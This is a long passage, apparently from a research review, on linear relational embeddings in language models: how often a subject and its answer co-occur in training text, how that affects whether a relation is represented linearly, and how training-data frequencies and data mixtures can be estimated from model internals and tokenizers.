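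The same relations tend to have high faithfulness in different models. The rank correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA 13B. The spread across relations must therefore come from something the models share, such as the nature of the relations or the text that people write about them, rather than from an accident of one training run.

Where an LRE works, it can recover a fact that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues misled GPT-J with prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence a third time. Over 11,891 such prompts across many relations, GPT-J gave the true answer 2% of the time. The LRE gave it 54% of the time when applied to the hidden state at the subject's last mention. So a subject's hidden state can still encode the true answer when the model's output follows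 the false prompt.

Hernandez and colleagues also found that results depend heavily on the layer. For athletes and sports, GPT-J's map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. They suggest that later layers replace information about the athlete with what is needed to predict the next word. For each relation, they searched for the layer and the number of directions that gave the highest causality score, so the scores in the table are somewhat inflated.

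### Counting at eight checkpoints

Merullo and colleagues kept 25 of the 26 factual relations. They dropped the one linking landmarks to continents because 74% of its answers are "Antarctica", so a map could do well by always giving that answer. They studied GPT-J, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. For the two OLMo models, they used eight checkpoints, saved after 41, 104, 209, 419, 628 and 838 billion tokens and after 1 and 2 trillion.

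At every checkpoint they fitted a new LRE for each relation, always from the same eight examples. Hernandez and colleagues had used only examples that the model answered correctly. Early checkpoints get many examples wrong, so following that rule would have meant using different examples at each checkpoint, which would have made the scores harder to compare. Examples the model answered incorrectly worked just as well. This makes sense if the Jacobian captures how the model gets from a musician to an instrument, even when the instrument is wrong.

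They then compared the causality scores with the counts from Batch Search for the OLMo models and with document counts for GPT-J. The correlation was 0.82 for co-occurrence, 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the frequency of the object alone. A correlation of 0.82 means a straight line through the points accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the scores. Pair counts also predict recall better than single counts do.

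Above a certain average count, the scores were consistently high:

| Model | Average co-occurrences above which the mean causality score exceeds 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

These figures come from the paper's main results and poster. The abstract of Merullo and colleagues' paper swaps the two models, giving about 1,000 for OLMo-7B and 2,000 for GPT-J. This is probably a mistake, since the exact figures match the plots for the individual models. An earlier workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, gives a single range of 1,000 to 2,000 for both models.

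The threshold seems to be the same throughout training. A relation that was already above it after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the training text, was very likely to have a good linear map by then. This is evidence that linear maps can form early in training if the subject and object appear together often enough.

It also suggests that the total number of co-occurrences matters more than their rate. If the rate were decisive, the threshold should have risen about fiftyfold between the first checkpoint and the last.

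However, different relations cross the threshold at different times. If the training text is evenly mixed, a relation with 1,998 co-occurrences per pair after 41 billion tokens will have about 97,000 by the end. Only very common relations can cross the threshold that early, and they may also be easier in other ways. The most informative cases are relations that start below the threshold and cross it during training, because the relation stays the same while its count rises. There can't be many such cases among 25 relations.

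### What the threshold does and doesn't apply to

To find the threshold, Merullo and colleagues average the co-occurrence counts of all the pairs in each relation, then look for the average count above which the relations have a mean causality score of more than 0.9. Because 0.9 is a mean across relations, an individual relation above the threshold can score less. A relation below the threshold can also score more than 0.9, and they write in the abstract that a linear representation forms "consistently (but not exclusively)" above the threshold.

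The threshold applies to a relation as a whole, not to single facts. France and Paris appear together far more than 2,000 times in Dolma, while the capital of a small island state may appear with its country much less often. Both pairs belong to the same relation and share one linear map, so the fact about Paris does not become linear on its own. A relation may also pass the threshold because a few of its pairs are extremely common.

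A single map can still work better for common subjects than for rare ones. Rohweder and colleagues tested Olmo 3 on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. Nine came from the original set of relations, and the other 13 appear less often in text. Olmo 3 knew all 22 capitals, but the map reproduced seven of the original nine and only five of the other 13. The map gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan. The sample is small, but frequency seems to matter within a relation as well as between relations.

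The thresholds are also counts of co-occurrences, and the share of co-occurrences that state the fact varies between relations. Two relations with the same threshold could therefore differ a lot in how many statements of the fact they need.

It is unclear why the three models have different thresholds. OLMo-1B needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as OLMo-7B, and both were trained on Dolma, so a larger model may need fewer co-occurrences. But GPT-J has the lowest threshold despite having slightly fewer parameters than OLMo-7B. GPT-J was also trained on a different corpus, and its co-occurrences were counted by document rather than by training sequence. Merullo and colleagues say that three models are too few to draw conclusions about size.

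### Star constellations

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a linear map. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but its causality score for the relation was 44%. A star and its constellation appeared together about 21 times on average in the full training data, about 1% of the model's threshold of 1,998. At the same rate, the average would reach that threshold only after about 190 trillion tokens.

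This is the clearest case of a model recalling facts without representing the relation linearly, and it fits the idea that linearity needs more exposure than recall. A model might store each star's constellation as a separate fact after a few examples, and develop a single linear map for all stars only after many more.

The accuracy may be high simply because many star names contain a form of the constellation's name. For example, the star "rho01 Cnc" is in Cancer, whose standard abbreviation is "Cnc". A model that has learned the abbreviations can answer correctly for a star that rarely appeared in its training data, so the 84% accuracy may not show that 21 co-occurrences are enough to learn a fact. Such names can also spoil the map. Rohweder and colleagues found that Olmo 3's hidden state for "rho01 Cnc" points towards machining and manufacturing, presumably because of CNC machines. Repeating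 the test with only traditional names, such as Sirius or Vega, would help.

The causality score can also be higher than accuracy. At one point in training, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a causality score of 65% but an accuracy of only 42%. This is possible because accuracy requires the true country for each dish, while the causality score only requires that an edit can change the model's answer to the intended country. Merullo and colleagues report that such gaps consistently closed as training continued.

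### How much the evidence can support

Apart from these exceptions, frequency, accuracy and linearity mostly rise together. In OLMo-7B, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence and 0.74 with accuracy. In the final model, accuracy and the causality score were within 11% of each other on average. Because the model usually also answers well on relations with high counts, the experiment can't easily show whether frequency produces the linear map directly or whether the map forms as the model learns the facts, however it learns them. Some other property of common relations might also explain both the accuracy and the linear map.

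The small number of relations limits the precision of all these figures. Measuring 25 relations at eight checkpoints gives 200 points per OLMo model, but the points for one relation are not independent. With 25 independent points, a correlation of 0.82 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 0.92, so the differences between 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66 are less certain than they look. The thresholds have four digits, but adding or removing one or two relations near a threshold could shift it considerably.

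The link was weaker in Olmo 3 7B, where Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness over 28 relations. Several differences could explain this. They measured faithfulness instead of the causality score, included relations such as first names and religions, and counted two names as co-occurring if they appeared anywhere in the same document. They also used only the finished model. Early checkpoints add many cases in which both the count and the score are low, which can make a correlation stronger. Even so, the figure of 0.82 may not apply to current models.

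A good map may also represent something more general than the relation it was made for. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation, and the maps often worked for related questions. For example, the maps from capital cities and from foods to their countries both seem to extract the country something belongs to. If so, text about food could help form the map for cities, and counting only pairs of cities and countries would underestimate the relevant exposure.

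A low LRE score doesn't prove that a relation has no linear representation, because the LRE is a rough test. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to match the model's own answer probabilities and found linear structure that the LRE had missed. They tested Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 on properties of whole sentences, such as tense, which have only a few possible answers.

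*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives evidence that bears more directly on the relations in the threshold experiment. It describes linear probes trained on 80% of a relation's subjects and tested on the rest. A probe scores 1 if the right answer ranks first among all tokens in the vocabulary, one half if it ranks second, one third if it ranks third, and so on. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.58 for facts about companies, two kinds of fact on which LREs often fail.

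Relations below the threshold may therefore have a linear map that eight examples are too few to find. Training such probes on OLMo's early checkpoints would show whether rare relations lack a linear map or the LRE fails to detect it.

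## Is co-occurrence itself what makes a relation linear?

Co-occurrence is probably only part of what makes a relation linear. Several theories explain how the statistics of text can produce linear structure, but none requires a subject and an object to appear together a particular number of times. In Olmo 3, the number of times they appear together predicts linearity less well than a measure of how readily the model associates a subject with the answer.

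### Word analogies

The best-developed theories are about word vectors like those of 2013, where "Paris" minus "France" plus "Spain" lands near "Madrid". These vectors come entirely from which words appear near each other. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out when the arithmetic should succeed. They start with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance, and add a second term:

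$$\mathrm{csPMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \log p(x,y) = \log\bigl[p(x\mid y)\,p(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The last form is the easiest to interpret: csPMI is high if each word strongly predicts the other.

If the vectors fit the co-occurrence statistics exactly, words with a higher csPMI have vectors that are closer together. The analogy holds when France, Paris, Spain and Madrid form a parallelogram, whose opposite sides have equal lengths. France and Paris must therefore have the same csPMI as Spain and Madrid, and France and Spain the same as Paris and Madrid. The four points must also lie in one plane.

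This condition doesn't require a minimum count. Doubling the corpus without changing its proportions wouldn't change any csPMI. Frequency matters because real vectors fit the statistics only approximately, and the errors are smaller for frequent pairs. In Wikipedia, common countries and their capitals have a median of 3,436.5 co-occurrences, and vector arithmetic solves 95.4% of these analogies. For countries and their currencies, the median is 19 and the accuracy is 9.2%. Across the 14 types of analogy that Ethayarajh and colleagues report, the rank correlation between median count and accuracy is about 0.71.

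More frequent co-occurrence does not always come with higher accuracy. Adjectives and their comparatives, such as "big" and "bigger", have a median of 194.5 co-occurrences and an accuracy of 87%, while American cities and their states have a median of 4,483 and an accuracy of 74%. csPMI varies more among the city-state pairs, which under the theory should make the analogy less reliable.

The proof also assumes that every word is equally likely to appear near itself, and that the two vectors these methods learn for each word (one as a target, one as context) have the same geometry. Neither assumption is exactly true. The theory predicts a correlation of −1 between csPMI and squared distance, but in real vectors the correlation is about −0.50.

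### Attributes shared by many words

Two words may not need to appear together at all. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, male or female. Each attribute affects independently which words appear nearby, so the probability that two words co-occur is a product with one factor per attribute. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

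$$\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)P(j)} = \sum_{k} \log P^{(k)}\bigl(\alpha_i^{(k)}, \alpha_j^{(k)}\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$. Because the attributes add up, changing "male" to "female" moves a word's vector by the same amount whether the word is "king" or "man".

In this model, the vectors for "king" and "queen" get their gender from all the other words that often appear near male or female terms. This would explain why analogies survive when researchers delete the pairs themselves from the corpus. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) extends the argument to continuous attributes. The vectors for the months of the year form a circle in many models. Because the season affects so many other words, the circle can survive even when no sentence in the corpus names two months.

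Perhaps the same is true of some facts. "France" and "Paris" share many neighbours, such as "French" and "Seine", so a high co-occurrence count may mean that plenty of other text links the two. A star and its constellation probably share far fewer. But both papers derive their results for word vectors, and the assumption that attributes are independent is a strong simplification.

### Next-token prediction

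Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, study a setting closer to a language model. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some yes-or-no concepts, here royalty, and leaves others open, here gender. The next token settles them all. The model represents the context by a vector $f(x)$ and each possible token by a vector $g(y)$, and gives the token a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$. It follows that

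$$\ln\frac{\hat p(\text{king}\mid x)}{\hat p(\text{queen}\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\bigr)$$

Suppose this log-odds has the same value in every context that leaves gender open, and the log-odds of "man" versus "woman" has that value too. Then king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so the two differences are equal in every direction the vectors span, and gender is linear at least in those directions.

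The condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, but that is unrealistic because the ratio of kings to queens in real text needn't match the ratio of men to women. Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument, based on how training works. When the context shows that the gender is female, the probability of "king" should be zero. An exponential never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps increasing the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king". As it does, the difference turns towards the direction that best separates female contexts from male ones. The vectors for "woman" and "man" are trained on the same contexts, so their difference ends up pointing the same way.

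This second proof covers only a simplified part of the training objective, and it describes the limit as training continues indefinitely. In simulations with three to seven concepts and random probabilities, the differences were nearly parallel, with average cosine similarities of 0.97 to 1.00. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues found only partial alignment.

Merullo and colleagues describe the log-odds result as a frequency-based condition. The result does concern relative frequencies, but it assumes the model has already learned the right probabilities, so it can't explain why a relation would need 2,000 co-occurrences. It also concerns single yes-or-no concepts, while a map from countries to capitals has to produce a different answer for nearly every country.

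### Correlated words in a small space

Linear structure can also save space. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of the words in a passage and then restore them. The vocabulary had 10,000 words, and the compressed version had at most about a thousand numbers, so the words had to share directions. The network restores word $i$ as

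$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Bigr)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is its direction, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

Researchers usually treat interference, the summed contribution of other words, as noise, but it helps if the words tend to appear together. "December" then helps restore "Christmas", so it is useful for the two words to have similar directions. In 81% of the passages containing "Beatles", the network restored the word better with the other words present than it would have from "Beatles" alone. Such arrangements need smaller weights, and they were more common when training penalised large weights or left the network very little room.

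In a network with 800 dimensions, frequency also affected how words could be decoded. A purely linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear one. With enough dimensions, however, the network gives frequent words nearly separate directions, and the structure that reflects their correlations disappears.

Correlations aren't necessary either. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to say whether one American city lies in a given direction, such as north-west, from another. Each pair appeared only once, yet a linear probe could read the coordinates of held-out cities from the network with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network learned coordinates because the task required them. None of these small networks handles relations such as "capital of", so their relevance to LREs is indirect.

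### An LRE without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues compared several possible predictors of linearity in Olmo 3 7B. Over 28 relations, they correlated the faithfulness of the LREs with document counts and with a new readout called the entity lens:

| Predictor | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Documents containing the subject | 0.14 |
| Documents containing both subject and object | 0.46 |
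| Share of the subject's documents that also contain the object | 0.55 |
| Documents containing the object | 0.57 |
| Entity lens | 0.74 |

The lens is essentially an LRE with the relation taken out. To apply it to Miles Davis, the researchers give the model the prompt "Miles Davis is known for" and take the hidden state of the name at layer 17. They do the same for a set of other people and calculate the Jacobian for each. The main version of the lens is

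$$\mathrm{EL}(e) = \operatorname{mean}_i\bigl[J_i(s_e - s_i)\bigr]$$

where $s_e$ is the hidden state for Miles Davis, and $s_i$ and $J_i$ are the hidden state and Jacobian for the $i$-th other person. An LRE has a similar term, but its Jacobians come from prompts about instruments, and it adds a constant that represents a typical answer.

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Rohweder and colleagues then ask Olmo 3 which instrument Miles Davis plays and look up where its answer falls in that ranking. A relation's score is the median position across its subjects, on a logarithmic scale. The median is about 7th for capitals and about 32,000th for company CEOs.

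So the relation affects the lens's score but not the lens itself, because the answer to look up comes from a prompt that states the relation. Surprisingly, a ranking made without any mention of instruments can indicate how well a linear map for instruments will work.

Subtracting the other people's hidden states can make the results worse, because it removes what those people have in common with the person being tested. When Rohweder and colleagues tested French speakers, "French" had a median rank of 47 if the comparison group contained no French speakers and 665 if it contained only French speakers. A version without the subtraction avoids this problem and has a correlation of 0.77.

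### How robust is the result?

The correlation hardly changed when Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the probability the model assigns to each answer in general (0.76), or for the number of subjects that share an answer (0.76). When they left out one type of subject at a time, such as all people or all countries, the correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.80.

The results vary more between models. The main version of the lens had correlations of 0.43 to 0.74 across seven models, with the highest in Olmo 3. For Qwen3 8B, a simpler readout that decodes the hidden state directly had a higher correlation than the lens (0.79 against 0.66). That model's correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the prompt.

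There are also only 28 relations. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.10 to 0.71 for co-occurrence and 0.50 to 0.87 for the lens. The lens may well be the better predictor, but these figures don't firmly establish that.

### The number of possible answers

Some relations are easy to fit because they have few answers. A map from first names to genders chooses between two, so it can do well even though people aren't known for their gender. Its faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than expected from its lens score. For the map from people to their fathers, where nearly every subject has a different answer, faithfulness was 38 points lower than expected. In general, the more subjects shared an answer, the more faithful the map was for a given lens score (rank correlation 0.60).

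Linearity also depends on the kind of relation. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) found that grammatical relations such as singular and plural are almost perfectly linear in three models. Encyclopedic relations were much less linear, especially when one word could have several correct partners.

### Faults in the relations dataset

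The LRE experiments and the lens both score only the first token of an answer. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 have names that start with "University", and Olmo 3 gave "University" as its answer for 54 of 91 people. Such overlaps are even more common for parents, with 61% of the mothers and 58% of the fathers sharing a first token with someone else in the same relation.

Years caused a more serious error. Olmo 3's tokenizer splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the first token of every year was a space. The maps for presidents' birth and election years therefore appeared 100% faithful. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the figures fell to 74% and 79%. Correcting these two relations, out of 28, raised the lens's correlation from 0.42 to 0.74.

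Other names lead the model to represent someone or something else. For Rolf Thommessen, an actor in the dataset, the lens's top token is "whistlebl", which Rohweder and colleagues trace to Thommessen, a Norwegian law firm known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens include "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. We can tell little about a hidden state that mostly represents another man from counting documents that contain "Barry Sobel".

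These faults may be one reason the lens does poorly on individual facts. The median within-relation correlation between an answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the LRE was only 0.24, and for universities the correlation was −0.40.

### Salience

Rohweder and colleagues think a relation is linear if its answers are salient, meaning that the subject readily evokes them in the model. They tested part of this idea by having Olmo 3 write freely about each subject and checking whether the answer came up. The country came up for 96% of cities, but the archenemy came up for only 6% of superheroes. Across 14 relations, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens put the correct answer in its top five. Its correlation with faithfulness, calculated from their published figures, is about 0.70.

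They also split LREs into the constant and the term that depends on the subject. When they replaced the capital map's subject term with the one from the largest-city map, it still gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, as many as before. The constant alone gave none. Apparently the subject term for Australia raises both Canberra and Sydney, and the constant determines which one the map outputs. With the lens as the subject term, the map gave only 7 correct capitals, so the neutral prompt misses some of what a relation-specific prompt brings out.

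*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that salience can't be the whole explanation. Lu and colleagues asked four models about invented subjects, which have no salient facts. The more linear the relation, the more often the models gave an answer instead of declining (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). One model placed the invented star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius. A linear relation seems to supply an answer of the right type even when the subject contributes almost nothing. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how often the relations appear in training data, which they say could affect their results.

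Their measure of linearity also gives a high score of 0.92 to the relation between stars and their constellations, although the two rarely appear together. The score for landmarks and their countries is 0.94. They fitted each map to three quarters of the available pairs instead of eight examples. But they scored it by whether its output points in roughly the right direction, and that test is easier to pass if all constellations have similar vectors.

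### Why do the two studies differ?

Merullo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between co-occurrence and linearity, against 0.46 here. The studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Merullo and colleagues | Rohweder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of linearity | Causality score | Faithfulness |
| Models | OLMo-1B and 7B at eight checkpoints; GPT-J | Olmo 3 7B, finished model |
| Co-occurrence | Same training sequence (same document for GPT-J) | Same document |
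| Averaging | Mean count over a relation's pairs | Mean count over a relation's pairs; also mean of logarithms |
| Correlation | Pearson | Spearman (ranks) |
| Relations | 25 factual ones | 28 with named subjects |

Counting documents instead of sequences is unlikely to matter, because the two counts had a correlation of 0.99 in Dolma. The choice of average doesn't explain the gap either, because the correlation in Olmo 3 was 0.42 with the mean of the logarithms, slightly lower than with the ordinary mean.

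The measure of linearity probably matters more. The correlation for object frequency is almost the same in both studies (0.59 and 0.57), while the one for subject frequency drops from 0.66 to 0.14. One possible reason is that a map can be faithful even for obscure subjects if the relation has only a few common answers. For example, the relation between athletes and their sports has 64 athletes per sport, and its map is 95% faithful. A good default answer raises the causality score less than it raises faithfulness.

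The two studies have 24 relations in common, so their sets differ less than one might expect from the totals. Rohweder and colleagues keep the relation between landmarks and continents, which Merullo and colleagues dropped, and add three relations about first names. Co-occurrence means little for the first-name relations, because a document that contains "Mohammed" and "Muslim" needn't say anything about a particular Mohammed's religion.

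Finally, Olmo 3's training text is about three times as long as OLMo's, so more relations may be above the threshold, where extra co-occurrences make little difference. That would weaken the correlation even if the threshold were real. Calculating both scores for Olmo 3 on the same relations would show how much each difference matters, and it would take fairly little compute. Rohweder and colleagues' whole analysis of seven models took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, plus 1,200 processor-core hours for the counts.

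### Could salience be an effect of frequency?

An answer may be salient because it appears in a large share of the documents that mention the subject, rather than in a large number of them. If most texts about Miles Davis mention the trumpet, a model would probably learn to associate him with it. The trumpet would be more salient for a trumpeter with 100 documents, 80 of which mention it, than the saxophone would be for a famous politician who appears near "saxophone" a thousand times in ten million documents. In Olmo 3, this share predicts faithfulness slightly better than the plain count (0.55 against 0.46), but the difference is too small to mean much.

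The lens's higher correlation doesn't rule out this explanation. Document counts contain errors from ambiguous names and from texts that mention a pair without stating the fact. The lens uses the same model, similar hidden states and nearly the same calculation as the LRE it predicts, which gives it an advantage over the counts. Frequency could therefore be the underlying cause of both the lens's and the LRE's results and still look like the weaker predictor.

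A better test would compare relations with similar document counts and check whether the lens still predicts which ones are linear. Rohweder and colleagues didn't report this comparison. They control for answer frequency with the model's probability for the first token, which is almost unrelated to faithfulness (−0.11), unlike the number of documents that contain the object.

Currencies are a problem for the salience explanation. Consistent with it, Olmo 3 rarely mentions a country's currency when it writes freely, the lens ranks the answer at about 31,000th, and the map is only 40% faithful. But in GPT-J, editing a country's hidden state through the map changed the currency as intended 98% of the time, and OLMo's currency map had a higher causality score than its company headquarters map. So a relation can have a linear structure that works well for editing even if its answers aren't salient.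 Salience may mainly explain how well an LRE reproduces the model's answers, which is the only measure of linearity that Rohweder and colleagues tested.

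## Can training frequency be read back from a model's internals?

If linear maps work better for content that appeared often in training, it should be possible to estimate the frequencies by measuring the maps. This would be most useful for open-weight models with private training data. Merullo and colleagues tried it on OLMo-7B and GPT-J, whose data are public. Their estimates often had the right order of magnitude for single names but were barely better than a constant guess for pairs of names.

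### How the predictor works

The predictor is a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a fact's measurements, such as whether a score is above 0.8, and then predicts a count. The forest averages these predictions.

For the fact that John Lennon was the lead singer of the Beatles, the forest predicts either how often "The Beatles" occurs in the training data or how often it occurs together with "John Lennon". Merullo and colleagues compared two sets of inputs to the forest. A model might simply be more confident about common names, so the smaller set contains the log probability that the model gives to the right answer and the model's average accuracy over five trials. The larger set adds four measurements from the relation's LRE: faithfulness, the causality score, its stricter "hard" version, and the log probability that the LRE gives to the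 right answer.

They fitted the forest to 23 relations in OLMo-7B and predicted the counts for the 24th, leaving out each relation in turn. This matters because names within a relation tend to have similar frequencies. Names of countries are common and names of actors' mothers are rare, so a forest fitted to some countries could predict the counts for others well just from the type of fact.

A prediction $\hat c$ of a true count $c$ is correct if it is within a factor of ten:

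$$|\log_{10}\hat c - \log_{10} c| \le 1$$

For a name that occurs 1,000 times, any prediction from 100 to 10,000 passes.

By this measure, the forest predicted about 70% of OLMo-7B's object counts correctly, about 30 percentage points more than without the LRE measurements. The average error on a logarithmic scale fell from a factor of about 67 to about 8. The hard causality score contributed most. When Merullo and colleagues shuffled its values among the facts, accuracy dropped by about 15 points, compared with 5 when they shuffled the faithfulness measurements.

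### From one model to another

To simulate a model whose training data is private, they fitted the forest to OLMo-7B, applied it to measurements from GPT-J, and used the Pile only to check the results. They then swapped the two models and repeated the test. Both times, they adjusted for the difference in how much text the models were trained on.

| Inputs | Objects, tested on GPT-J | Objects, tested on OLMo-7B | Pairs, tested on GPT-J | Pairs, tested on OLMo-7B |
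|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRE measurements | 65% ± 12 | 49% ± 12 | 76% ± 12 | 68% ± 8 |
| Log probabilities | 42% ± 10 | 41% ± 9 | 66% ± 9 | 60% ± 7 |
| None (always guess the mean) | 31% ± 15 | 41% ± 17 | 57% ± 15 | 67% ± 16 |

The result for objects in GPT-J is a clear improvement. In the opposite direction, the LRE measurements add only eight points, which is less than the spread in the result. So the success on GPT-J may not carry over to a third model.

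The LRE measurements add little to what a researcher could already guess about a pair. Most pair counts lie close together, so guessing the mean gets 57% and 67% of them right. This makes pairs seem easier to predict than objects. In the earlier test on OLMo-7B, the average error for pairs was even slightly smaller than for objects (a factor of about 7).

This is odd, because the causality score correlates more strongly with pair counts than with object counts. But that correlation compares averages for whole relations, many of them at early checkpoints, while the forest predicts each pair separately in a finished model. Faithfulness may also be a better guide to object counts. In Olmo 3, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness was lower when the subject appeared in a large share of the object's documents (a rank correlation of −0.41). A name like "Australia", which appears in many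 texts that have nothing to do with the subject, fits this pattern.

### Australia, Boötes and Princess Diana

Merullo and colleagues list some of the object counts that the forest predicted for GPT-J:

| Subject | Object | Predicted count | Count in the Pile | Off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 |
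| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.6 |
| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 |

The forest can also get rare names right. It predicted 59 occurrences for "Caroline Bright", who appears 48 times.

Australia and Portuguese come from relations about countries. Several other relations about countries were available for fitting, but none about stars were. The forest estimated that Boötes, a constellation, was about as common as "Portuguese". Arcturus is the brightest star in Boötes, so GPT-J may link the two strongly even though few texts mention the constellation, and the forest can't distinguish a strong link from a common name. Some writers leave out the two dots in "Boötes", so the count may be too low, but even ten times as many mentions would leave the prediction 35 times too high.

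The two predictions for Princess Diana differ by a factor of 44, although the count for her name is the same in both cases, because the forest's inputs depend on which son the prompt mentions. Averaging predictions over subjects might help for Australia, which is the answer for many landmarks, but Diana has only two sons. The geometric mean of her two predictions is about 870, which is still 31 times too low.

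### Using the predictor on a closed model

When the training data is private, nobody can tell which estimates are like the one for Australia and which are like the one for Boötes. If the forest did as well as it did on GPT-J, its estimates for about one object in three would be too high or too low by more than a factor of ten. Merullo and colleagues give no guarantees beyond the settings they tested, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions without more information.

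The random forest could easily do worse on models that differ more than GPT-J and OLMo-7B, which are similar in size and learned mostly from English text. Current models have usually trained on far more text, and their LRE scores may vary too little to predict counts from. A random forest also can't predict a count above the highest one it was fitted to, except through the adjustment for total training text, and developers don't always publish that total.

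Merullo and colleagues also suggest checking whether a model was trained on a particular domain, such as Java code, by looking for the linear maps one would expect, but they didn't test this. Olmo 3 would be a good model to try it on.

### Frequency and token embeddings

A more direct method for single tokens is to examine their embeddings, the vectors that represent them before the model's first layer. In many models, training changes a token's embedding only when the token appears in the input, apart from weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly. Tokens that never appear therefore keep short embeddings.

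Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used embedding length and similar measures to find under-trained tokens, which can make a model produce garbled text. They checked the method on OLMo 7B by counting every token in the model's first pass through its training data. The measures correlated strongly with the counts across ten orders of magnitude. However, the counts are for individual tokens, so they don't show how often a name like "Princess Diana" appeared, because it consists of several tokens that each occur in other phrases too.

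When a model's training data is private, estimating token frequency from embedding length requires some calibration. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, did this for four open-weight models. They studied the 256 tokens for single bytes, which tokenizers use to spell out characters missing from the vocabulary. They estimated how common the ordinary tokens were from 540 megabytes of public text in 33 languages, plotted these frequencies against embedding length, and used the resulting curve to estimate a frequency for each byte token.

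Thirteen byte values can't occur in valid UTF-8 text, and in all four models exactly these thirteen had far shorter embeddings than normally trained tokens.

For the bytes that spell out rare characters, the typical frequency read from the embeddings was lower than the estimate from public text by about 11% in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, a factor of four in Qwen3.8-27B, and a factor of 50 to 60 in Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B. In the last two models, embeddings get longer as tokens become more common, then shorter again past a certain point, so a very common token can look like a much rarer one. The curve shows where this happens, but the random forest does not. Both frequencies are estimates, because the true counts are private. Alibaba also hasn't said how many tokens it trained Qwen3.8 on, so nobody outside the company can convert that model's frequencies into counts.

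Embedding length depends on several things besides frequency, so a long embedding doesn't always mean that a token was common. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) found that the non-English tokens with the longest embeddings in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, included Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke asked gpt-oss and GPT-5 to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, and they failed on many, while Claude 4 got them all right. Finke takes a correct translation as evidence that the phrase appeared in training at least once, which seems safer than relying on embedding length.

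### Estimating the data mixture from a tokenizer

Such phrases get into a vocabulary because of how developers build tokenizers. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text. The order of the merges therefore reflects frequency in that sample. This order is often public even for closed models, because customers use the tokenizer to estimate their costs.

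Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use this order to estimate what share of the sample was English, code and so on. Suppose a sample contains only English and Python code. Per thousand bytes, "th" occurs 20 times in English and 5 times in Python, while a double space occurs 0 times in English and 60 times in Python. If the tokenizer's first merge was "th", the share of English $\alpha$ must satisfy

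$$20\alpha + 5(1-\alpha) \ge 60(1-\alpha)$$

so at least 73% of the sample is English. Each later merge adds more inequalities of this kind, and a linear program finds the shares that violate them least.

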